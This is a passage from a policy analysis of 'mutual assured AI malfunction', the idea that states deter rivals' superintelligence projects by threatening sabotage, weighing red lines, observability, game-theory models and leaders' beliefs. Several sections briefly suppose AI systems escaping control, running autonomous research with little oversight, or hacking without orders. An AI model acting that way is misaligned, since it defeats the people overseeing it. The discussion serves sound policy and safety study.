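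The most awkward recommendation is that states should avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation, because weak security also lets in criminals and terrorists, whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep away from dangerous AI. As a possible compromise, Delaney suggests that governments favouring MAIM could stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, which would keep out most intruders but leave the most capable states some access. Politicians would still have to explain why they chose to leave a strategic industry open to Chinese hackers. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend greater resilience instead.

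### Intelligence recursion as a red line

A threat of this kind needs a red line, a threshold that triggers a response when crossed. The proposed red line is an "intelligence recursion", which Hendrycks and Khoja define as fully autonomous AI research and development. Thousands of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers would cross it, but engineers using AI to write code faster would not.

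This line is attractive because a recursion combines both dangers. It is the most plausible way for a small lead to become a large one, and human oversight would be weakest while it ran. Suppose a recursion makes research ten times as fast, and a rival starts its own six months later. By then the leader has made what would ordinarily be five years of progress. A lead that hardly mattered before the recursion might now be enough for the leader to dominate its rival.

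The definition also has a loophole. Because it covers only fully autonomous research, a developer could leave a few people in charge of decisions the AI would have made equally well, then deny crossing the line. A government relying on this red line would have to define how much human involvement was enough and find out how much there really was.

### Whether the lead would be decisive

The case for sabotage is weak if nobody can gain a decisive lead, and Wildeford and Delaney give three reasons to doubt that anyone can. Progress may remain gradual, as it had been since 2022, with China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Nuclear powers could also protect their arsenals well enough to retaliate against a state with much better AI.

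The first reason does not fully answer the argument, because a six-month gap could matter far more once AI systems do the research. The defender who commented on their article made this point, and agreed that states have less cause for sabotage if they are confident the gap will stay small. The defender also suggested that theft is itself a form of MAIM, since it narrows the gap. But Delaney points out that a country with less compute could remain behind even with the same model as its rival, so a stolen model might not be enough for China.

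Hendrycks and Khoja support their view of recursion by quoting Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, on how AI could accelerate its own development. Both men run companies that benefit from high expectations, so their statements are poor evidence of what will happen, though better evidence of what governments may fear. A Chinese analyst reading them could reasonably decide not to risk the country's security on both men being wrong.

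The nuclear objection is harder to answer. James Fearon, whose work on commitment problems explains why a rival might attack, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI will not enable a state to reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or defend perfectly against it. Nobody could test such a complicated operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its command systems from outside networks.

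If Fearon is right, the case for MAIM is much weaker. An American lead would threaten China less, because China could still retaliate, and attacking would be riskier, because America could retaliate too. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of the research institute RAND gives the best answer available to supporters of MAIM. He argues that leaders act on what they believe, so a government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible. This keeps the prediction that sabotage may happen plausible, but makes deliberately preserving the threat of sabotage look less attractive, since it could lead to war over a mistake.

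### Whether the red line comes too late

David Abecassis, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tested the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Three concern the red line. A state must be unable to take the forbidden action without crossing it, and its rivals must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The deterrer's capability and will must both be credible, and the threatened harm must exceed the gain. The state being deterred must also respond to potential harms and gains.

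Abecassis thinks the proposal fails mainly because of its red line. By the time AI systems are doing all the research, a project may be very close to producing something dangerous. If that research ran at ten times the normal speed and a rival took three months to discover it, agree on a response and act, the project would by then have made two and a half years of ordinary progress. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify an attack.

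An earlier line is difficult to define in terms of capabilities. Training a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, even if nobody intended this. Developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know less than they do. Developers can also improve a model considerably after its main training has finished.

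Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also say that red lines need not be precise. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by shutting down the American power grid.

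This second argument is stronger than the first. Vague threats can deter, but they usually work better when the forbidden act is easy to recognise afterwards. Everyone would know if a cyberattack had taken down the American grid, but an AI company could move from 90 to 95 per cent automated research without any comparable event, and another government might not learn about it for months.

Abecassis also found the proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of attack will persuade rivals to accept inspection, but a state needs inspection to know whether a rival has crossed the line that would justify the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ones unrelated to AI, unless the rival opened its data centres. That would be large-scale blackmail, and the rival might well refuse.

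He would prefer to move the red line much earlier, to advanced chipmaking or to the concentration of enough compute to train the most capable models. Foreign governments could monitor these more easily. But such a line would block most advanced AI development, including work that nobody intended as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for earlier lines, and say that better transparency could help states commit to them. The two sides therefore share some ground, though it looks more like arms control than the original proposal.

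### What rivals can observe

Even a well-chosen red line works only if someone can see when a project crosses it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would watch chips, compute and data centres because these are visible, and would miss advances in algorithms, model architecture and the efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. It cost considerably less to develop than comparable American models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

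Arnold adds that breakthroughs may come too quickly for intelligence agencies to follow, and that the agencies would have to monitor many companies at many sites. More intensive spying is dangerous because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the results too, so the rival may not tolerate it. The rival would also have an incentive to spread false information about how far behind it was.

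If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. It might also overlook a real attempt. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that one large AI project in twenty is a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence agency correctly classifies 90 per cent of bids and 90 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would correctly identify 45 bids and wrongly accuse 95 harmless projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

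Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for communication and inspection would help. They are right that the problems Arnold raises would exist without MAIM. But MAIM asks governments to prepare attacks and to act when they see a threat, so a false alarm would do more damage under it than under a policy of waiting. Whether MAIM reduces the danger depends on how quickly inspection improves compared with the preparations for sabotage.

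In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because she thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objects in the same volume that speed is already leading companies to neglect safety and security. Kreps's suggestion also requires the race to be open, and competitors who expect sabotage have a strong reason to keep their work secret.

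### Whether the threat would deter anyone

A threat to destroy a project may not persuade its owner to abandon it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that stops its AI programme loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. The state may as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

Whether the threat of sabotage would persuade a government to stop racing alone depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a government values being first to superintelligence at 100 and must spend 10 on the project whether or not it is sabotaged. Having no project while its rival keeps one is worth 0. If sabotage would succeed with probability q, racing is worth 100(1 − q) − 10, so stopping alone is better only if q is above 90 per cent.

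The threat is stronger if sabotage comes with further damage or if the rival also agrees to stop. In the table, the further damage is worth 100 and mutual restraint 40.

| Threat or offer | Value of stopping | Sabotage deters if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage only | 0 | 90% |
| Sabotage with further damage | 0 | 45% |
| Sabotage, but the rival also stops | 40 | 50% |
| Further damage, and the rival also stops | 40 | 25% |

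The values are arbitrary, and a larger prize would raise every threshold. Abecassis doubts that sabotage could come near the certainty the first row requires. He expects it to delay a project, since developers can restore an earlier version of a model or move to other machines. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the players representing the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. He has not seen any attack in these games halt AI development. This result fits what happened to Iran's nuclear programme, though players in a game may not act as governments would.

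This leaves two ways to strengthen the threat. A state can also threaten targets beyond the AI project, which raises the risk of a wider war. Or it can offer to stop its own project too, which makes the threat more effective without making it more violent, if each side can check on the other. Caution might also help, because Abecassis grants that leaders who dislike risk may give up a project that is likely to fail even when continuing has the higher expected gain.

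Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even when a state refuses to stop. Rising pressure would steer the state away from the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, and force it to spend money on protection. If it pressed on, everyone would know that its intentions were hostile, and other states could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that a state under this pressure would continue whatever the consequences.

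The first part of the reply is reasonable, because a threat that makes a race slower and less reckless is useful even if the race continues. But revealing hostile intentions does not necessarily help to keep the peace, as Powell's example of Britain in the 1930s shows. A state that hardens its facilities might also fear sabotage and have no plans for domination, in which case the threat would have caused the very behavior treated as evidence against it.

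### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and argue that none is as strong in MAIM. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, easy to attribute and visible in time for the victim to respond. The victim can be confident that some of its weapons will survive and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand the situation. A bid for AI dominance may be ambiguous and hidden, sabotage may fail, and the technology may escape control.

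Hendrycks and Khoja say the comparison with MAD is partly a misunderstanding. MAD punishes an attack after it happens, whereas MAIM would prevent a project from succeeding. Prevention does not require a surviving arsenal in the way retaliation does, and it can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which they call preemptive, though it was preventive.

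Their distinction is correct, but it does not answer every objection. The claim that sabotage works without attribution conflicts with their view that early escalation on the ladder can itself convey that a project has crossed a line. An engineer would not get that message from an unexplained failure, and a government that blamed the wrong country might retaliate against it. Covert sabotage can delay a project or send a warning, but it is hard to do both with the same operation.

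Wildeford and Delaney also note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review, a statement of nuclear policy, raised the possibility of nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might fear such retaliation more than it fears American superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja use American threats to show that vague red lines deter, but those threats also give China a reason not to carry out the attacks on which MAIM depends.

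Iran is a discouraging model too. Years of sabotage and threats did not persuade its government to give up enrichment, even though it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Whether MAIM can work without agreements

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that one advantage of MAIM is that the threat of sabotage could stabilise relations between the powers without lengthy treaty negotiations. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that if states are rational and do not adopt cooperative measures, "escalation is unavoidable". They think a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

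The two positions can be partly reconciled. Hendrycks and Khoja say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while more stable ones include verification and enforcement. States can also cooperate informally, by discussing red lines or placing data centres away from cities. Still, the default situation sounds much less like MAD in the reply than in the original proposal, which predicted a deterrence regime that was already forming. The reply is closer to a warning that states will attack each other's projects unless they make arrangements to avoid it.

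Those arrangements would be difficult to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that civilian and military AI are so closely connected, and often so similar in function, that inspectors would need extensive access to a country's economic and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. Such standards might reassure governments about weapons, but they would do less about recursion, which could take place in an ordinary commercial laboratory.

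Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to give states a reason to solve these problems, because no wary government would accept a voluntary halt that it could not enforce. This is plausible, and deterrence and arms control did develop together during the Cold War. But a state that expected an attack might instead disperse its computers and conceal its work, as Iraq did after Osirak, which would make inspection harder when it was most needed. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr would rely on mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

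Even successful mutual sabotage would only delay superintelligence. Governments could use the delay to negotiate a halt or make AI safer, but they could also use it to prepare a better-hidden project. If they made no use of the delay, they would have to keep disabling each other's work for as long as anyone wanted to build superintelligence, while improvements in chips and algorithms made each new attempt cheaper.

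The proposal's supporters and critics also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues described the threat of sabotage as unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the coercion comes from the state seeking total dominance, and that its rivals would be defending themselves. Most governments now treat training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. That could change, as attitudes to nuclear deterrence did, but a state that acted before then would struggle to persuade others that it was the victim.

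### How likely the regime is

Delaney has tried to quantify the prediction. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American lead in superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three will happen.

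The same figures imply a 42 per cent chance of serious attacks and a 17 per cent chance that the United States continues in spite of them. The figures are personal judgements, and the result is sensitive to small changes in them. It would be 39 per cent if each were ten points higher and 15 per cent if each were ten points lower.

The calculation also does not properly account for successful deterrence. Delaney counts the second step as satisfied only if attacks cause a delay, but a perfect threat would make the United States hold back without any attack. He recognises that Washington might choose not to race for this reason. Properly including that possibility would raise his estimate by an amount that depends on whether American leaders would believe a threat that China had not yet begun to carry out.

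A 25 per cent chance does not settle whether MAIM would be desirable. Delaney compares a peaceful slowdown with an American race and with a war that turns nuclear. Someone who thinks AI is nearly impossible to control without a long pause may accept a considerable risk of conflict to get one, but someone who expects control to be manageable, or considers nuclear war far worse than Chinese or American dominance, would not.

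### AI hacking and the lower rungs

The escalation ladder assumes that a state can begin with espionage and covert sabotage before it considers anything worse. As AI gets better at hacking, both become easier and available to more countries. A government that would never bomb a data centre might readily approve a cyber operation that its own AI systems could carry out quickly.

A state that is falling behind may be at a disadvantage in hacking the leader. If the leading AI project also has the best hacking systems, it can use them to find and fix its own weaknesses before a rival finds them. The rival would then have to break into the best-defended project with inferior tools. Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, but said that advances in AI-assisted attack or defence could change this.

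AI also makes actions on the lower rungs less effective as signals. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods, and that autonomous systems might carry out attacks with no clear operator. A company that discovered an intrusion might then be unable to tell whether it was a state's warning, a crime, or an AI agent acting without orders. As such incidents become more common, each one reveals less about a rival's red line.

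Delaney suggests that China could tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the United States afraid to use it for military purposes. This could delay any decisive advantage from the project, though it would not stop the project itself. The better AI became at concealing changes to software, the harder it would be to disprove the claim.

The most worrying possibility for a supporter of MAIM is that AI makes cyber defence too good. Delaney argues that imperfect security could prevent escalation, because a state that can see into a rival's project and disrupt it electronically has less reason to use missiles. If those methods stopped working, a frightened government would have to choose between a physical attack and letting the project continue.

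## Whether leaders would order an attack on a rival's AI project

An intelligence agency may carry out small acts of sabotage under standing orders, but the head of government would almost certainly have to decide whether to launch a missile strike on another power's data centres. No leader is known to have faced that decision over an AI project. The evidence on what a leader would do comes from political analysis, role-playing exercises, mathematical models and leaders' remarks about AI. Much of the analysis comes from RAND researchers who comment on one another's drafts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem.

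### When a preventive attack is most likely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether the prospect of AGI could tempt states to go to war if rapid progress towards it continued. From three scenarios, they concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, in issue 430 of his newsletter *Import AI*, quotes four variables described as the most important: the shift in power that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

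Burdette and Demelash think leaders are most likely to attack a rival's AI project when they believe that AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect these gains to come quickly and to stay with whoever gets AGI first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind can hope to catch up. For example, a model might design a better missile in a week, but its owner would still have to build the factory and train the crews.

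How well an attack would work depends on how developers reach AGI. If they need ever larger data centres, a rival can try to destroy the few sites that matter most. If better algorithms matter more, there may be little worth bombing, since other computers could run the same algorithms.

The main drawback of an attack is the risk of retaliation and general war. Between nuclear powers, such a war could be more likely to destroy the attacker than the rival's AI would be. Covert sabotage is less risky but usually delays a project less, so the methods leaders are willing to use may not solve their problem.

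To order an attack, leaders would also have to expect the rival to use its new strength against them, either by going to war or by making excessive demands. Britain's first nuclear test in 1952 gave the United States no reason to attack Britain. A Chinese leader who expected a war over Taiwan would have more to fear from American AGI than one who expected the two countries to keep trading.

If each of these four conditions independently had an even chance of holding, all four would hold about one time in sixteen. But they are probably not independent, because a leader who thinks AGI would be decisive will accept higher costs to stop it, and may also see more hostility in a rival's decision to build it. Burdette and Demelash think leaders "might roll the iron dice" if they expected to be at the mercy of enemies bent on destroying them and believed they could use force without starting a general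 war.

### Why the state ahead might attack

Supporters of MAIM expect the state that is falling behind to attack the leader. Burdette and Demelash concluded that war is more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one. They reached the same conclusion in a revised version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

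Their variables suggest why a state that already had AGI might be more likely to attack than one that was behind. The state that was behind would have to attack based on a forecast, before anyone had shown what AGI could do. A state with AGI would know what its rival was about to gain. It might also have the best cyberweapons and defences, which would make an attack more effective and less harmful to itself. The research on nuclear programmes gives this some support, as it found that preventive conflict is most likely when a much stronger state confronts a weak but rising one.

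A pivotal act, in which the first project to reach AGI uses it to stop all the others, would be an extreme case of the same thing. The typology of strategic responses in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* covers both what leaders would do if a rival were about to win the race and what they would do if they won it themselves and then faced challengers.

American restraint during the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 suggests that a state with an AGI monopoly might not use it against its rivals, but this evidence is weak because the United States had so few bombs. Such a state could also benefit from its monopoly peacefully, for example by outgrowing its rivals or offering them access in return for restraint.

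If Burdette and Demelash are right, the danger of war continues after one country reaches AGI. The country in second place would be in the most danger just as it was about to catch up. If the United States reached AGI first, its government would have to decide whether to let China reach it too, though American advocates of racing often assume that getting there first would make the country safe.

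### The risk of convincing leaders

Clark concludes from the study that people who work on AI policy face an uncomfortable choice. They can explain to leaders how powerful AI may become, or they can mostly keep quiet and hope that it brings stability when it arrives. Most people would choose to inform leaders, but leaders who become convinced that AGI is decisive are the most likely to attack a rival over it.

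Suppose leaders think an attack has a 30 per cent chance of preventing their country's decline but would do them 40 units of harm. If they think the decline would do 100 units of harm, they will not attack, because the expected benefit is only 30. If someone persuades them that the decline would do 200 units of harm, the expected benefit rises to 60 and the attack looks worthwhile, even though the rival's project has not changed.

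Analysts can hardly keep quiet any more about how powerful AI could become. The heads of AI companies publicly predict enormous gains in capability, and in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a race to AGI. If careful analysts said nothing, leaders would still hear about AI from people with a commercial interest in it. Leaders might also become convinced of its power suddenly, during a crisis, with no time to check what they were told.

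Good advice could also make leaders less alarmed. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* contains an argument that people easily overstate the military advantages of getting AGI first. Enemies adapt, so even a perfect intelligence would have a limited chance of an easy victory, and AGI on the battlefield would face many of the obstacles that already make decisive victories between great powers difficult. Policymakers who accepted this would have less reason to hurry, hide their work or attack. But a government needs a better reason to accept the argument than that it is calming, because the government could fall dangerously far behind if the argument is wrong.

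Such reassurance would have to cover nuclear weapons above all. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage warns that a state may feel an overwhelming "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Evidence that its submarines remained hidden might reassure such a state even if a general argument about the difficulty of war did not.

### Two models of the race

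Leaders may also come to believe that AGI is dangerous to everyone, including whoever builds it. A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, helps show that this belief has a different effect from the belief that AGI is decisive. The paper defines AGI as a technology that marks a sharp break with existing AI and brings materially different payoffs.

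In the model, two countries, without knowing each other's choice, each choose once between a careful baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, representing the danger of misuse, loss of control or war.

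Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. The table gives one country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of c.

| Choices | Payoff if the shared cost is 10 | Payoff if the shared cost is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates, its rival is careful | 74 | 44 |
| It is careful, its rival accelerates | 26 | −4 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 20 |

When the shared cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both therefore accelerate and receive 50, although both would have received 60 by being careful, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When the shared cost is 40, each country does better by matching its rival's choice. It is then stable for both to be careful or for both to accelerate, though both countries would prefer to be careful together.

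The situation changes from one to the other when c equals (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 in this example. A larger prize for being first makes a race more likely, and a larger shared danger makes cooperation possible. Someone briefing a president on AI could therefore encourage or discourage a race, depending on whether the president found the prize or the danger more convincing.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Until then, the countries receive smaller benefits from AI, and each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. Suppose that the shared cost is 10 and that each round without AGI gives a country 5 if both are careful, 4 if both accelerate and 7 if it alone accelerates. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, staying careful is worth more than breaking the arrangement (about 105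 compared with about 91). If the chance is 50 per cent, breaking the arrangement is worth slightly more (67.5 compared with 65).

Restraint might therefore last for years and then collapse as AGI came to seem imminent. The model cannot show this directly, because the chance of AGI is the same in every round. If governments expected that chance to rise, they might expect the collapse and give up restraint earlier.

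Neither country in this model can attack the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds that possibility in a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage because, as in any prisoner's dilemma, each side prefers to sabotage whatever it expects the other to do. This resembles the tabletop exercises in which American and Chinese teams covertly damaged each other's projects and both carried on.

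Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the competition worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition can help the two countries cooperate in Abraham and colleagues' model. Perhaps repetition helps only if a country that has lost one round can still punish its rival in the next, and a wonder weapon might prevent that.

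Root also finds that cooperation on nonproliferation may become possible once the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. In both models, fear of a shared disaster appears to be the most promising basis for restraint. This is partly because both assume the countries are certain about dangers that real governments dispute. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge assuming complete information and identical payoffs for the two countries.

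Fear of disaster can support a treaty when both countries share it, but it can give one country a motive to attack when the other is much less afraid. In the example, suppose China puts the shared harm at 40 and the United States puts it at 10. The United States will accelerate whatever China does. China's best response within the race is to accelerate too, an outcome it values at 20, though it would value mutual care at 60. China would therefore gain 40 if it could force both countries back to a careful pace, and it might accept some risk of war to do so.

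### Exercises and games

Role-playing exercises can show how people act on such beliefs, although the players risk nothing by being wrong. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play the main participants in an AI race, including the American and Chinese governments. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The game's developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time. They also found that interruptions to the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the situation less stable.

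The attackers in these games were behind in AI, which fits MAIM better than it fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion. But people who play a game about transformative AI already accept that AI may be transformative. A real cabinet would have to conclude this from disputed intelligence, with its own cities at risk if it was wrong.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about how the American government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could have carried out only by bypassing its usual procedures.

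The exercises support the view that belief in a first-mover advantage pushes people towards drastic action, though an aggressive response need not be an attack. The loss of the usual procedures is also worrying, because those procedures give sceptics a chance to object. In 1963, State Department analysts had time to argue that a Chinese bomb would change little, and their study seems to have helped prevent an American attack.

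### Proposals for strikes on Chinese data centres

Some American analysts now discuss such an attack openly. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the race into four phases: both countries pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it, and both have it. He warns that these phases may blur together if nobody can observe a clear moment when AGI arrives.

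Stokes recommends that the US government use a scenario exercise to work out when and how it might try to keep China from building AGI. He also wants the government to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. If a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI or close to it, he thinks the government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could be preventive, coming before China had AGI. Officials would have to decide which facilities to attack and with which weapons, and consider what might follow.

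This is advice to consider an attack and rehearse the decision. It comes from a private organisation, so it is not evidence of American policy. An exercise might even persuade officials that no good option exists. Mazarr, who opposes threats of this kind, says that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A few training sites would be easier to hit, but the attackers would need to know that those sites were the important ones.

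Other parts of Stokes's analysis weaken the case for striking early. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. It could increase a country's power through economic growth, influence over information or new military capabilities, but the country would first have to find tasks that AGI performed well and more cheaply than the alternatives. If that took years, the United States could wait to respond until after China had AGI, when American leaders would know more about the threat. Stealing the technology would then be an alternative to bombing, since it would help the United States catch up without destroying anything.

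Stokes also considers a large-scale loss of control over AI. Stealing the system would not help in that case, because a second country running the same dangerous system might make matters worse. If American leaders expected a Chinese project to escape control, they would have a reason to act before it succeeded, whatever they thought about the balance of power.

The same list of recommendations includes both diplomatic channels with China and preparations to stop China from developing AGI. Governments often negotiate with countries they also prepare to fight. But Chinese officials can read these recommendations, and they would find it hard to tell whether the preparations are for an unlikely emergency or show that the United States intends to keep China behind.

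### What leaders seem to believe about superintelligence

The danger of an attack depends on whether leaders take superintelligence seriously. Public evidence suggests that China's leaders have not organised their policy around it. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as messy, mixed and still developing. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

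Mazarr likewise writes that most reports on official Chinese thinking agree that Chinese experts do not see a moment of severe strategic disadvantage approaching. They view the competition as gradual and think the use and spread of AI matter as much as the quality of the best model. They also expect less powerful open-source models to help China gain influence over AI networks abroad. Leaders who share these views have little reason to bomb an American data centre.

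Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American ones. This is a prudent assumption for planning, but it is not evidence of what President Xi Jinping believes. Delaney thinks China will probably come to fear an American lead, and argues that it would probably have time to notice and respond if superintelligence took months or years to emerge. He also recognises that China might be less afraid because even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. Delaney is predicting what China will expect in future, so he could be right even if its government is fairly relaxed now.

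Mazarr writes that officials and AI leaders in Washington assume the United States is ahead and can stay ahead. Abraham and colleagues note that the White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership in AI. A government that believes it is ahead has little reason to attack to prevent a foreign monopoly. If Burdette and Demelash are right, it may be more willing to use force later to protect a monopoly of its own.

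There is much less evidence about Moscow. President Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the country leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", as CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) recounts. If he meant it literally, Russia would have a strong motive to disrupt other countries' projects, because it has little chance of winning the race itself. But he made the remark long before today's AI systems existed, and it doesn't indicate what he would be prepared to do.

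None of this shows what leaders say in private. Historians learned how seriously Kennedy's advisers had considered attacking China's nuclear programme mainly from records declassified later. A government planning sabotage would also have good reason to appear unconcerned. Leaders' beliefs can change quickly too. Mazarr accepts that his assessment could prove wrong if a single great threshold appeared and made one side confront possible strategic defeat.

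### Restraint and resilience

Governments can try to make attacks less likely without threatening each other's AI projects. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the strategies for doing this into denial, punishment and positive inducements. Denial means hardening or hiding facilities so that an attack is unlikely to succeed, punishment means threatening to retaliate, and positive inducements make peace more attractive through transparency and shared technology. Retaliation is a weak answer to cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible.

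Mazarr relies mainly on denial and inducements. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch foreign progress closely, keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that made others fear subjugation. The most important part of his plan is resilience, which includes dispersing and defending data centres, keeping spare capacity and preparing society to function through disruption.

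Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence by making first strikes a permanent policy. He would instead ensure that a country could withstand an attack on its AI industry and retaliate.

Mazarr's proposal depends on superintelligence arriving in many small steps, unevenly across fields and by several technical routes. There would then be no single moment when one side gained total dominance or when an attack was called for. He expects the more serious danger to come from a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI system that causes harm on its own. Bombing another country's data centres would do nothing about most of these.

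If AI research accelerated suddenly, the plan could be dangerous. Resilience would protect a project just when rivals had most reason to fear it, and a supporter of MAIM could fairly object that this makes a bid for dominance safer. The promise not to attack would also be hardest to keep then. Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and he treats promises as a basis for further measures.

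Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy, "AGI Rideout," that requires less cooperation. The United States would focus on avoiding disaster however the transition unfolded, without trying to win the race or slow it down. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons.

Resilient American data centres would give China less to gain from attacking them, while defences against Chinese weapons would make it safer for the United States to wait rather than attack if China seemed likely to reach AGI first. Burdette and Demelash also recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AGI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. But spare data centres would be little help if a superintelligence escaped from a foreign laboratory.

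### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss some of these problems. According to CNAS, their leaders talked about AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. In September the two governments announced an AI dialogue.

If both governments already think a race would be too dangerous, each mainly needs confidence that the other will hold back, which regular talks may help to provide. Talks will not remove the incentive to race if both think being first is worth the risk. Abraham and colleagues argue that even governments that share a fear of disaster would need ways to exchange information and verify each other's commitments. They cite nuclear arms control and the Biological Weapons Convention as cases in which adversaries accepted restraint because of a common danger. However, the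 convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme after joining it.

A more modest use for the dialogue would be to explain incidents. If an AI agent broke into a foreign computer system without orders, that country's government might take it for state sabotage. A quick explanation through an established channel could prevent retaliation, provided that government had some way to check it.

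## How long destroying computing capacity would delay a rival

If sabotage on the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder failed, a frightened government might consider destroying its rival's data centres. Its leaders would want to know how long this would delay the rival, and they could not estimate that from past attacks. Bombing delayed a possible Iranian nuclear weapon by about half a year, but chips and uranium are too different for that figure to apply to data centres.

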